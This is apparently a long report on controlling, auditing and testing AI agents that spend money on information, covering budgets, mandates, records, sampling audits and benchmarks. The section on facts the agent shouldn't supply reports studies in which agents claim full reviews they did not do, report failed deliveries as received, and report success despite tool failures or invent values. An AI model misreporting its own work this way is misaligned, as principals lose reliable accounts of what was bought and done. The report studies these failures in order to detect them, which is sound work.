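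Agents often make several requests at once, so the software has to reserve the money for each request before paying it. If $100 remains and two $60 requests arrive together, the software could approve both unless it sets aside $60 for one before checking the other.

According to Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Agents that transact* (2026), its AgentCore payments service enforces spending limits "deterministically at the infrastructure layer", so the limits apply regardless of the model's output. The service was still in preview in July 2026. Each payment session has an expiry time and can have a budget, and the service denies further payments once the session expires or reaches its budget (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*). A failed payment doesn't count against the budget.

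The example session in AWS's *Create a payment session* lasts 60 minutes and allows $100 of spending. The budget is optional, so a developer has to remember to set one, and it applies only to a single session. If an agent's software opened ten such sessions in a day, the agent could spend $1,000 unless something else capped the total. The principal should therefore set a separate daily limit and keep the agent from opening sessions itself. Computing costs need their own limit, because the session budget covers only payments to sellers.

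Alerts are a much weaker control, especially if they rely on billing data. With a 24-hour delay, as in the DN42 case, an agent that spends $5 a minute could spend $7,200 before the first alert.

### Valid credentials and current instructions

Payment software can also approve a purchase that the principal has just forbidden. In Luitel's example, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one. The shop accepts the order because the agent uses a still-valid access token, a piece of data that a website accepts as proof of permission, which the user approved weeks earlier. The instruction not to buy exists only in the agent provider's records, which the shop can't see.

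At the Army's Fort Hood, 317 of the 1,242 cardholders no longer belonged to the units that had issued their cards, but the cards still worked. Permission that outlasts the job is risky whether a person or software holds it. A principal can reduce the risk by issuing a new credential for each task, with an expiry time and spending limit that match the mandate.

Luitel proposes attaching a signed record of the user's rules to each request and having the shop check the purchase against that record at checkout. A rule against buying would then block the order even if the agent had general access to the account. The same rules would still apply if the agent passed the job to another agent.

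Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates records of the limits the user approved and of what each participant in the transaction saw, Luitel explains. A $100 session budget in AgentCore payments can stop an agent from spending more than that, but it can't show a shop that the user didn't want to buy anything. AP2's records can help show what the user authorized, but the user's limits protect the money only if someone checks them before the payment.

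### Who pays when an agent exceeds its mandate

When an agent breaks its spending instructions, the principal usually bears the loss at first because the money has already gone. Under ordinary American agency law, a principal generally has to honour a purchase if the seller reasonably believed, because of something the principal did, that the agent had authority to make it. The principal can then seek compensation from the agent. An AI agent has no money to pay it, so the principal would have to claim against the company that supplied the agent, and the contract may rule that out. The law is also unsettled on how far rules written for human agents apply to software.

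Better records can help show what happened, but they don't determine who should pay. Luitel notes that AP2 does not decide who bears the loss. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents with authority to act for a user to keep real-time records of their actions, but it would not expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the shop's order and the payment. A principal who gives an agent a large budget should therefore agree with the supplier in advance on who will cover unauthorized purchases.

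### What the theory of delegated search can guarantee

Even within its mandate, an agent may search in a way that suits its own preferences better than the principal's. Kleinberg and Kleinberg studied this problem in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018). Their principal can't search and can only accept or reject the result. A regulator reviewing a proposed merger is in this position, because the companies have already chosen the structure that suits them. Beyhaghi and Cai describe the delegation gap as the principal's loss from delegating the search.

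Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel (2022), in *Delegated Pandora's Box*, extended this work on searches that cost money. In their model, the principal announces which results it will accept. The agent then opens whichever boxes it likes and proposes a result. Both know the odds for each box, but they may value the contents differently. Bechtel and colleagues calculated what share of the gain from searching in person the principal can be sure of when it delegates. For a search that ends with one choice, the answer depends on who pays:

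| Who pays for the search | What the principal can secure |
|---|---|
| Both bear the cost, and each option either succeeds with a known value or is worth nothing | At least a quarter |
| Both bear the cost, and options can have more than two outcomes | No fixed share. With n options, it can shrink in proportion to 1/n |
| The principal pays everything | No fixed share. It can shrink in proportion to 1/n^(1/4) |
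| The principal pays everything, but delegating halves the cost of each search | At least half |
| The principal chooses how to split each cost | At least an eighth |

When the agent shares the cost of searching, the principal's problem is getting it to search at all. The agent won't pay to inspect an option unless it has a good enough chance of finding something it likes and the principal will accept. To keep the agent searching, the principal may have to accept results that are worthless to the principal.

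An AI agent has no money, so its situation is closest to the case in which the principal pays for everything. In that case, the agent has no reason to stop searching. Suppose, following one of Bechtel and colleagues' constructions, that 10,000 archives each charge 80 cents for a search, and each has a 1% chance of holding a document worth $100 to the principal. A principal searching in person would stop at the first copy, after about 100 searches on average, for an average gain of $20.

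An agent may have its own preferences among copies, such as for a certain format, and keep looking for a better one at the principal's expense. If it searches every archive it is allowed to use, the principal does best by allowing only 23. The agent then has a 79% chance of finding nothing, and the principal's average gain falls to $2.24. A cap on spending is therefore a poor substitute for an agent that stops searching at the right time. If delegating cut the price of a search to 40 cents, the principal could allow 92 archives and gain about $23.50.

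Bechtel and colleagues' results are about the worst case. Unlike their principal, a principal with an AI agent can use software to check each delivery as it arrives and stop paying for searches once a suitable copy has turned up. In the archive example, that would restore the full $20. An agent that mostly shares the principal's preferences would also do much better than the worst case.

In other ways, their assumptions are too generous for AI agents. Their agent can't misdescribe what it found or claim to have searched somewhere it hasn't, but a language model can do both. The principal should therefore check the deliveries and receipts itself. Like Weitzman, they assume the odds for every box are common knowledge.

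An agent with no money can't pay a share of the cost, but a developer can do something similar by subtracting the cost of each search from the model's training reward. The guarantee of an eighth doesn't carry over easily, because the principal needs to know what the agent values in order to choose the split. Bechtel and colleagues proved that without that knowledge, the principal can't secure any fixed share. Developers don't know exactly what preferences a model has picked up in training.

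The rule that secures half of the gain is simple enough to use in a mandate. The principal sets a minimum standard, allows only sources whose reservation price is at least that high, and accepts only results that meet it. Restricting the sources matters as much as rejecting poor results, because the principal pays for each search before it can reject the result.

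## Keeping records and auditing purchases

To judge whether an agent bought the right things, the principal needs an audit trail, a record from which someone else can reconstruct what the agent bought, why, under whose authority and with what result. Spending limits aren't enough for this because they only cap how much the agent can lose.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes an "evidence envelope" that would link each payment to the mandate, the budget, the seller's identity, the quote, proof of delivery and any escalation to a person. An auditor can use these records to check that the agent had permission and received something for the money. To judge whether the information was worth buying, the auditor also needs to know what the agent believed beforehand, what it would have done without the purchase, and which alternatives it rejected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety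 Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's reasoning and rejected plans along with its actions, and protecting the log against tampering.

A completed record for the credit report on the new supplier might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to sign the supplier contract, by 5 p.m. on Friday | Mandate |
| Belief before buying | 70% chance that the supplier is good | Agent, before payment |
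| Best action before buying | Sign, worth $2,500 on average | Agent, before payment |
| What could change it | A bad rating (31% likely) would mean not signing | Agent, before payment |
| Expected value | $2,900 | Agent, before payment |
| Full cost | $510: the $500 price, plus $10 for review and delay | Agent, before payment |
| Alternatives | Sign now; factory inspection for $10,000, rejected because perfect information is worth only $4,500 | Agent, before payment |
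| Authority | Credit reports allowed up to $600; purchasing manager approved on Wednesday at 10:40 | Mandate and approval system |
| Quote | $500 for a current report on this supplier, valid until noon | Payment software |
| Payment | $500 to the agency's verified address at 10:41, with transaction number | Payment system |
| Delivery | Report arrived at 10:42; company, date and format correct | Receiving software |
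| Result | Good rating; chance of a good supplier now 91% | Delivered file and agent |
| Decision afterwards | Company signed on Friday | Company's contract records |
| Outcome | Blank until the supplier's first year ends | Company's contract records |

A record this long isn't worth writing for very cheap items. At $10 per million tokens, 300 tokens of reasons cost $0.003, three times the price of a $0.001 filing. The agent can instead give its reasons once for a whole class of purchases, while software records each quote, payment and delivery.

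### Facts the agent shouldn't supply

Records of the approval, quote, payment and delivery should come from the systems that handled them, because agents often describe their own work inaccurately. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked which files each one had read from. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. The agents weren't buying anything, but a buying agent could just as easily write that it had compared three sellers when it had looked at one.

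Chen and colleagues found similar errors in spending. An incorrect expense report was the main cause of 10 of their 175 failed payment runs, and some agents reported failed deliveries as received. The researchers detected these errors by comparing the agents' reports with the settled charges and the deliveries.

An agent may report success even when it can see that a tool has failed. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 tasks with a visible tool failure, and the models falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses. In the first three models tested, false reports were concentrated in tasks where the user demanded a definite choice or wanted the failure hidden. The overall rate fell to 0.8% when the models had to fill in fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. The wording of the instructions changed too, so the fields may not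 account for the whole improvement.

A purchase can also fail without producing an error message. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a failure honestly when they are told about it, but mostly invent values when they have to infer it. The software that receives a purchase should therefore check whether the file is empty or covers the wrong company, and flag a failed delivery before the agent reads it.

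The company that runs the agent could still alter its own logs. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service an agent calls should sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The receipt includes the time, the result and a fingerprint of the response (a short code that changes if the response changes). The owner can then check that the response the agent used is the one the service sent. Figuera acknowledges that services have no reason to issue such receipts yet. A dishonest service could also sign a receipt for worthless data.

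### Recording reasons before the answer arrives

The agent has to supply its own beliefs and estimates, and it should record them before it sees what it bought. Otherwise, it can choose reasons that fit the answer. For example, if it buys a supplier's rating and the rating is bad, it can write that it had doubts about the supplier all along.

Asking the agent to remember what it believed doesn't solve this. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models how likely an everyday event was, then told them it had happened and asked them to reconstruct a forecast without using that knowledge. In the four models formally tested for this, the reconstructed probabilities were slightly lower on average than the original ones, whereas people usually make the opposite error. Claude Sonnet 5.5's reconstructions were about four percentage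 points higher without the instruction to ignore the outcome than with it. In the supplier example, a four-point difference would change the report's estimated value by about $520, which is more than its price.

Payment software can refuse to pay until the agent has recorded its reasons, then lock those fields with a timestamp. It can handle approvals the same way. GAO's audit report *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) describes several transactions that officials approved only after the auditors had asked for proof of approval.

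### Matching the order, delivery and charge

Companies that buy goods often use three-way matching. They compare the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the seller's invoice, and pay only for goods that appear in all three. If a company orders 100 chairs, receives 90 and gets a bill for 100, it pays for 90 and queries the charge for the other 10.

When an agent buys data, the order is its request and the quote it accepted, the delivery is the file, and the invoice is the charge in the payment system. The credit report passes the check because the quote and the charge are both $500 and the file covers the right supplier. It would fail if the agency had charged $550 or sent a report on a different company with a similar name.

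Basic x402 payments settle before delivery, so software can check that the request, quote and price match before paying, but can check the file only afterwards. If the file is wrong, the software can block further purchases from that seller.

A match shows only that the seller sent the kind of file it promised. The figures in it could still be false.

A duplicate purchase can pass all three comparisons because the second payment has its own order, delivery and charge. Software therefore still has to search past receipts for duplicates. Comparing file fingerprints makes that search easier, but it misses an old file that the seller has redated.

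Payment records alone don't contain enough detail to audit purchases. The Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* (2019) explains that card statements rarely list individual items, so reviewers need invoices and receipts. At the US housing department, auditors found inadequate documents for 47% of the transactions they had questioned, and couldn't tell what officials had bought, for whom or why. A blockchain payment record likewise gives an amount and an address but doesn't identify the file purchased.

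### The hindsight error

The good rating in the completed record did not change the decision, since the company would have signed anyway. The purchase was still right, because there had been a 31% chance of a bad rating that would have stopped the company from signing.

Suppose the agent buys the same report on 100 suppliers like this one, for $51,000 in total. On average, 31 ratings are bad and 69 are good, and the good ones don't affect the decision. The agent can't know in advance which ratings will be bad. If it stopped buying the reports, the company would be $239,000 worse off on average, even after saving the $51,000. An auditor who counts only purchases that changed a decision would therefore be wrong to treat the 69 reports with good ratings, which cost $35,190, as waste.

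People find it hard to ignore outcomes when they judge decisions. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) showed this with descriptions of medical decisions and gambles. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of the experiments with 692 people. Everyone read about a man with a heart condition who had an operation with an 8% risk of death. Some learned that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the physician's decision to operate at 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even those who said that outcomes shouldn't count gave better ratings after a success.

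An auditor should judge each purchase from the record fields the agent completed before paying, without seeing the result. The auditor should still fault careless estimates. For example, if a company's own files showed years of good dealings with a supplier, its agent should have worked out that a report on that supplier was worth nothing.

Results become useful when the auditor looks at many purchases together. If the agent's estimates are right, about 31 of the 100 ratings should be bad, and the number would usually fall between 22 and 40. If only 11 are bad, the agent is probably too pessimistic about suppliers. We would expect 11 bad ratings if each supplier had a 98% chance of being good, and in that case all 100 reports were a waste of money.

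The company can also track how the suppliers it signs perform. About 63 of the 69 with good ratings should turn out to be good. It won't learn how the suppliers it rejected would have performed, though their record with other customers may give some indication.

### How many purchases to check

Software can match every order with its delivery and charge, but judging whether a purchase was worthwhile often takes a person. That person can check a random sample of records instead of reading them all.

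If 5% of purchases were bad, the chance of 59 random purchases all being fine would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Finding no errors in 59 random purchases therefore supports an error rate below 5%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 random purchases with no errors. The number of purchases needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate.

| Errors found | Sample needed to support a rate below 5% | Sample needed to support a rate below 1% |
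|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The auditor should choose the sample size in advance, because adding purchases to the sample until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high. If a planned sample of 59 contains one error, the auditor can conclude only that the error rate is below about 8%. The total number of purchases hardly matters, so a sample of 59 is enough whether the agent has made ten thousand purchases or ten million.

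These figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad purchase. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, a clean sample of 59 supports a rate below 6.25% instead of 5%.

At $4 a review, 59 reviews cost $236 and 299 cost $1,196. If an agent spends $3,000 a month and wastes 5% of it, the waste is $150 a month. Checking 59 purchases every month would cost more than that, but checking 59 a year could be worthwhile.

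The error rate also counts a $0.001 filing and a $500 report equally. An auditor who cares about money can review every large purchase and sample the small ones, or pick random dollars from the total spent and review the purchases they paid for, which makes each purchase's chance of selection proportional to its price.

Targeted sampling finds more bad purchases than random sampling for the same effort. Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 purchases are bad, and software flags 100 suspicious ones, of which 40 are bad. Reviewing those finds 40 bad purchases, while reviewing 100 at random finds one on average. But the 40% rate among flagged purchases doesn't reveal the overall rate, and the flags miss 60 bad purchases. GAO's *Auditing and Investigating the Internal Control of Government Purchase Card Programs* (2003) recommends random samples to test whether controls work and targeted searches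 to find misuse.

### What GAO's audits found

GAO used both methods in two audits of purchase cards across the US government.

| | 2008 audit | 2017 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Card purchases from July 2005 to June 2006 | Over 17 million small purchases in fiscal year 2014 |
| What the main random sample tested | Authorization, and receipt by someone other than the buyer | Purchase receipt, request or advance approval, and final approval |
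| Share that failed | Nearly 41% | 22% |
| Targeted search | Found numerous cases of fraud and abuse | Reviewed 20 high-risk purchases and found none improper |

In its 2008 audit, GAO also asked agencies to locate 1,058 items they had bought, and they couldn't find 458 of them. One cardholder had embezzled more than $642,000 from a firefighting fund over six years. But the 41% is not a fraud rate, because GAO didn't design the audit to measure how common fraud was.

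The 2017 audit better shows how missing records relate to misuse. GAO randomly chose 100 purchases from the Department of Defense, 100 from the Department of Veterans Affairs and 100 from other agencies, then weighted the results to represent all three groups. It estimated that 22% of purchases lacked complete documents, give or take five percentage points, but only 2% were improper.

Only five purchases in the sample were improper: a $2 charge approved by mistake, a split purchase, uniform items that the wrong person bought, and two purchases with no documents. GAO ruled out fraud in the first three but couldn't in the other two. Missing records were therefore usually a sign of poor filing, but without any records the auditors couldn't tell whether a purchase was legitimate.

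The targeted search found purchases that looked odd but had good explanations, such as doughnuts for a Coast Guard vessel and wigs for a hospital patient. Finding nothing improper among 20 purchases chosen this way doesn't show that misuse was rare, and the random sample is better evidence for that conclusion.

The fall from 41% to 22% doesn't measure improvement either, because the two audits tested different things. The 2017 figure doesn't cover whether someone other than the buyer received the goods. GAO tested that separately and estimated that 28% of purchases failed the test.

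Automatic controls made some of the missing records less important. Of the 60 sampled purchases with incomplete documents, 11 were made with cards that worked only for public transport and had a monthly limit. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which tracked each purchase in an online system, had a lower rate of incomplete records (13%).

Records also cost money to keep. According to GAO, the Interior Department refused to require written requests or advance approval for small purchases because it expected the rule to cost more than it saved. Payment software can record an AI agent's purchases much more cheaply. A missing record is then more worrying than a cardholder's lost receipt, because it may mean the agent found a way to pay outside the software.

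### Auditing purchases the agent didn't make

An audit of payments can find overspending but not underspending. Signed receipts don't help because, as Figuera points out, a call the agent never makes leaves no receipt. The principal can instead take the full list of tasks from its own system and remove those with a payment. The remaining tasks are the ones the agent completed without buying anything, including those where a limit or a reviewer blocked a purchase.

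The auditor can then review a random sample:

1. Look up the agent's answer, its confidence, and the best source it considered but didn't buy.
2. Search separately for permitted sources that the agent overlooked.
3. Buy the most promising source, if it is cheap enough, and check whether it would have changed the answer for the better.
4. Compare the average benefit across the sample with the average full cost.

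Suppose an agent answered 1,000 questions without buying a $2 search for any of them, and each wrong answer costs the principal $50. The auditor buys the search for 100 of the questions and finds that it would have corrected eight answers. Each search would therefore have saved 0.08 × $50 = $4 on average, which is $2 more than its price, so skipping all 1,000 cost the principal about $2,000. This estimate is rough, because the true share of answers corrected could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, and at 4% the searches would only break even. A larger sample would narrow this range and might also show which kinds of question need a search, so that the agent could skip it for the rest.

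Judging a decision by a single result is a hindsight error here too. The agent may have been right to skip a search that would have corrected its answer, or to buy one that changed nothing. If the agent was 98% sure of answers that were right 80% of the time, the principal should recalibrate the agent's confidence before raising its budget.

Buying a $500 report for every sampled task would usually cost too much. For expensive sources, the auditor can check the agent's estimates against what the agent knew at the time and buy the report only in a few randomly chosen cases. If the agent kept no record of why it didn't buy, the auditor can still work out what the report would have been worth, but can't tell whether the agent misjudged its value or never considered it.

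## Testing whether purchases follow what the principal wants

An audit finds bad purchases only after the money is spent. To check beforehand whether an agent will buy well, the principal can test it on decisions where the principal already knows the right purchase. An agent can succeed often, spend little or stay within its budget and still buy the wrong things, so none of these measures is enough by itself.

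Suppose a company is considering 100 suppliers, with the same payoffs as in the earlier supplier example. Fifty have a 0.7 chance of being good, and the other 50 have a 0.98 chance. A credit report costs $500, and the budget is $50,000. Each report is worth $2,900 for a supplier with a 0.7 chance and nothing for one with a 0.98 chance. The table compares four agents that all use the reports correctly once they have them.

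| Agent | Right decisions | Spending | Within budget | Company's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys every report | 92.5% | $50,000 | Yes | $695,000 |
| Buys no reports | 84% | $0 | Yes | $600,000 |
| Buys only for uncertain suppliers | 92.5% | $25,000 | Yes | $720,000 |
| Buys only for near-certain suppliers | 84% | $25,000 | Yes | $575,000 |

The agent that buys every report makes as many right decisions as the best agent but wastes $25,000. Checking only whether an answer is correct can also miss a duplicate payment, as Chen and colleagues note. The best and worst agents spend the same amount, and all four stay within the budget. Looking at success and spending together helps, but the principal then has to decide how many dollars another right decision is worth.

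The mix of cases also affects how well an agent appears to do. If all 100 suppliers were uncertain, the agent that always buys would look perfect, and if all were near-certain, so would the agent that never buys. Wu and colleagues therefore scored each agent on whichever of two groups of tasks it did worse on.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two versions of the same decision that differ in one thing. If the difference makes the report worth buying in only one version, the agent should buy it only in that version. The table gives six pairs for the supplier decision. Unless otherwise noted, the chance of a good supplier is 0.7, the report's full cost is $500, and the company is indifferent to risk.

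| What changes | First version | Second version | Value of the report | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $2,800 | $3,000 | $2,900 in both | Buy, then don't |
| Prior belief | 0.7 | 0.98 | $2,900, then $0 | Buy, then don't |
| Stakes | Gain $10,000 or lose $15,000 | Gain $1,000 or lose $1,500 | $2,900, then $290 | Buy, then don't |
| Source accuracy | Agency catches 80% of bad suppliers | Agency catches 20% | $2,900, then $200 | Buy, then don't |
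| Remaining budget | $5,000 | $600 | $2,900 in both | Buy, then don't |
| Stated preference, with the report at $3,500 | Indifferent to risk | Risk tolerance of $20,000 | $2,900, then $3,990 | Don't buy, then buy |

In both versions of the budget pair, the agent knows it will soon need a $550 court search, worth $4,000, for another decision. With $600 left, it can't afford both the search and the purchase being tested, and the search gains the company more. The change in the last pair should make the agent more willing to buy, while the changes in the other pairs should make it less willing. The last pair therefore catches an agent that becomes more reluctant to buy whenever something changes.

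The tester can run the pairs as follows:

1. Calculate the value of the report in each version and write down the right choice before the agent sees either. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) used expected changes written in advance to score medical recommendations.
2. Set spending limits high enough that they don't make the choice for the agent. The $600 limit in the sample mandate would block the report at either $2,800 or $3,000.
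3. Give the agent each version in a fresh session, so that it can't compare them.
4. Run each version about 20 times, because a model can make different choices on the same request.
5. Add control versions that change something irrelevant, such as the wording, the supplier's city or the order of the sellers. The purchase should stay the same.
6. Record both the purchase and the final decision about the supplier.

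*HOLogicBench* (2026) used a similar design to test reasoning about legal and financial rules. Each of its 250 cases included one edit that should change the answer and one that should not.

Pairs can also test an agent in the middle of a task. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) edits only the last thing an agent observed. In the supplier example, that could be the first credit agency's rating. A second agency's report is worth about $130 after a good first rating and nothing after a bad one, so if the report costs $50, the agent should buy it only after a good rating.

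The tester should run the prior-belief pair in two forms. The first states the probabilities, 0.7 and 0.98. The second replaces them with evidence, such as a short record for a new supplier and years of good dealings with an old one. An agent that passes only the first form can use probabilities but estimates them badly, so recalibration may help. An agent that fails the first form isn't using the stated probabilities properly.

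### Wording and sellers' praise

An agent that changes its choice when a price changes may not be responding to the price, because models can respond to almost any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, 14.1% of the model's answers changed. The first figure alone would have suggested that the model was sensitive to gender, but the difference between the two was too small to support that.

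A tester should compare each meaningful change with a rewording of about the same length. If raising the report's price from $2,800 to $3,000 changes 15% of purchases and rewording the request changes 14%, the agent is barely responding to the price. Comparing how often the agent buys across repeated runs also helps, because a tester who looked only at the most common choice would miss a fall from 95% to 60%, which is a large response to price.

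Detecting the influence of sellers' praise takes a more sensitive test. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured that influence in money. They showed models two matched headphones or coffee machines, added a sentence of praise to one, and raised the praised product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They varied which product came first and which one carried the praise.

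Several kinds of praise looked equally strong at equal prices but had very different effects on how much GPT-4o would pay. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product described as "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but a 1.6% premium cancelled that effect. It took a 21.4% premium to cancel the effect of claiming that a product was the best-selling model with over 100,000 customers. On a $500 credit report, that premium would be $107.

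The results varied between models, and the text models tested are now old. A large premium can also mean that a model is not very sensitive to price. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, Nova Micro still picked it 44% of the time. The tester therefore needs a version without praise for comparison.

For a single credit report, the tester can raise the price in steps to find the switching price, above which the agent buys less than half the time. With a prior of 0.7, the switching price should be about $2,900. If it is $2,000, the agent undervalues the report. If adding praise raises it from $2,900 to $3,300, the praise lets the seller charge $400 more. The tester should state the report's accuracy both with and without the praise, since praise might otherwise be reasonable evidence of quality.

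### Scoring regret in dollars

A count of wrong choices gives a $100 mistake the same weight as a $2,400 mistake. Dollar regret measures how much worse off the principal is, on average, than if the agent had chosen correctly. The regret for each choice is the full cost minus the value when the agent overspends, the value minus the full cost when it underspends, and zero when it chooses correctly.

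The test has four cases. In the first three, the prior is 0.7 and the report costs $500, $2,800 and $3,000 respectively. In the fourth, the prior is 0.98 and the report costs $500. The agent should buy the report only in the first two cases.

| Agent | Right choices | Average overspending regret | Average underspending regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys every report | 2 of 4 | $300 | $0 |
| Buys no reports | 2 of 4 | $0 | $1,250 |
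| Buys any report under $1,000 | 2 of 4 | $250 | $50 |

The overspending average covers the two cases in which the agent shouldn't buy, and the underspending average covers the other two. Because they are calculated separately, adding more cases of one kind can't hide errors on the other. Adding the two averages together would hide the difference between the first and third agents, which would both score $300. The first agent needs to learn when to stop buying, while the third follows price instead of value and makes both kinds of error.

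An agent can also buy the right report and then misuse it. If it pays $500 for the report and signs the contract despite a bad rating, the company loses the $2,900 that the report should have added. The tester should record this separately as a decision error, since changing the agent's budget won't fix it.

### Measuring value by running a task both ways

For many real tasks, nobody can write down the probabilities needed to calculate V. A tester can instead save the agent's work just before a possible purchase, then have the agent continue from that point several times with the purchase and several times without. *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) did this for web searches. On one question about a poet's birthplace, the agent was right in all four runs with a search and in one of four without.

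Across one set of 400 questions, allowing searches raised the share of right answers from 69.4% to 73.6% and average token use from 1,069 to 6,829. Ning and colleagues convert the gain in accuracy into money by assigning a dollar value to a right answer. If a right answer is worth $0.20 and tokens cost $1 per million, searching adds an average of about 0.84 cents of value per question and costs 0.58 cents. If a right answer is worth only $0.10, searching costs more than it adds.

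The benefit of searching varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21.4 percentage points on a larger set, but the methods that Ning and colleagues tested explained less than 2% of the variation. Forecasts adjusted with past results better predicted which questions the agent would get right, but 99.9% of that improvement came from recognising difficult questions and almost none from recognising where a search would help. A hard question may stay hard after a search, and an agent that searches whenever it is unsure will often waste money.

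If the agent could not tell from the request that a search would help, the tester should score its choice against the average benefit of searching on similar questions. Using the benefit measured on that one question would judge the agent in hindsight.

### Ask2Decide

In planning problems, a solver can calculate exactly which facts matter. Tang and colleagues used this in Ask2Decide, their November 2026 benchmark, and found that models barely distinguish useful facts from useless ones. Its 43 tasks include scheduling drivers and assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records, and must ask an operator for the missing facts. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent can't ask whether there are any other constraints. The agent can receive up to 15 messages, then submits a plan, which it can revise twice if it is rejected.

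A plan's loss, ℓ, is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of a hidden fact h is the regret of not knowing whether it holds:

Δ = minₓ max{ℓ(x; without h), ℓ(x; with h)}

The solver finds each plan's larger loss across the two possibilities, then picks the plan for which that loss is smallest. Suppose a $100 route works only if a road is open, and a $120 route works either way. The solver picks the $120 route, which costs 20% more than necessary if the road is open. The regret is therefore 0.2, and the agent should ask about the road.

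A fact can affect the outcome without affecting the plan. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so the regret for that price is zero once the agent knows the other facts. The price of maltose changes the best blend, so its regret is positive. Because one fact can make another matter, Tang and colleagues calculate each fact's regret twice, first with the agent knowing only the records and then with it knowing all the other hidden facts.

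They also included 95 controls called twins. Each twin resembles a useful fact but concerns a different object and doesn't change the best plan. In one task, the useful fact is that vehicle 1 has to return by 10:00, which changes the best routes, and the twin is that vehicle 2 has to return by 10:40, which has no effect on them.

| Model | Questions per task | Useful facts uncovered | Twins uncovered | Loss of first plan | Loss with every fact supplied |
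|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The ranges of 39–52% for useful facts and 32–41% for twins therefore describe the three models that asked questions regularly. Each model did each task only once, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the preference for useful facts may be weaker than it looks. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions, an average of 11.2, but uncovered useful facts no more often than twins (37% versus 39%).

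Much of this weakness was not visible in the models' final plans. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its average loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans. A test of purchases should likewise score what the agent buys before anyone corrects it.

To check how people would answer, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. The participants sent 321 replies to an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When the agent's plan was wrong, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A language model playing the operator with a simple prompt left it out 7% of the time.

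| Operator | First plans that couldn't work | Final plans that couldn't work |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| Language model with a simple prompt | 48.5% | 6.1% |

The simulated operator made the agent's first plans look worse and its final plans slightly better. Tang and colleagues then used the human sessions to build a more realistic operator, which left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. On 24 tasks, the agent produced a larger number of perfect final plans with the new operator, but its average loss was also higher. The results with both operators supported the main conclusion that missing information caused most of the bad first plans. A test with simulated sellers could have a similar flaw if those sellers volunteer useful facts that a real seller would charge for or withhold.

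Ask2Decide tests questions that an agent asks people for free, so it can't show whether the agent would stop buying information when it costs too much. Its regret formula also leaves out probabilities. For the supplier example in dollars, it gives $10,000 whether the chance of a good supplier is 0.7 or 0.98, but perfect information is worth $4,500 in the first case and $300 in the second. A tester who adapts the benchmark to purchases should keep the twins but label each item with V and C.

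### Consistent choices can still be wrong for the principal

Calculating regret requires knowing the full cost of a purchase, including any delay or attention, which can be hard to measure. Economists rarely observe information costs directly (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2026, *Modeling information acquisition*). In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) developed a test that doesn't require measuring them. It checks whether someone's choices fit at least one consistent trade-off between better decisions and the cost of information.

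The tester needs to know the payoffs, the odds of each state, and how often the agent took each action in each state. The choices then have to meet two conditions, which Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, explain with data from an experiment:

1. **No improving action switches.** Across all the cases in which the agent took a given action, no other action would have done better on average. An agent that signs contracts after bad ratings can fail this condition.
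2. **No improving attention cycles.** Moving the agent's information from one problem to another, in any rotation, would not raise the total payoff. An agent that investigates small contracts and neglects large ones can fail this condition.

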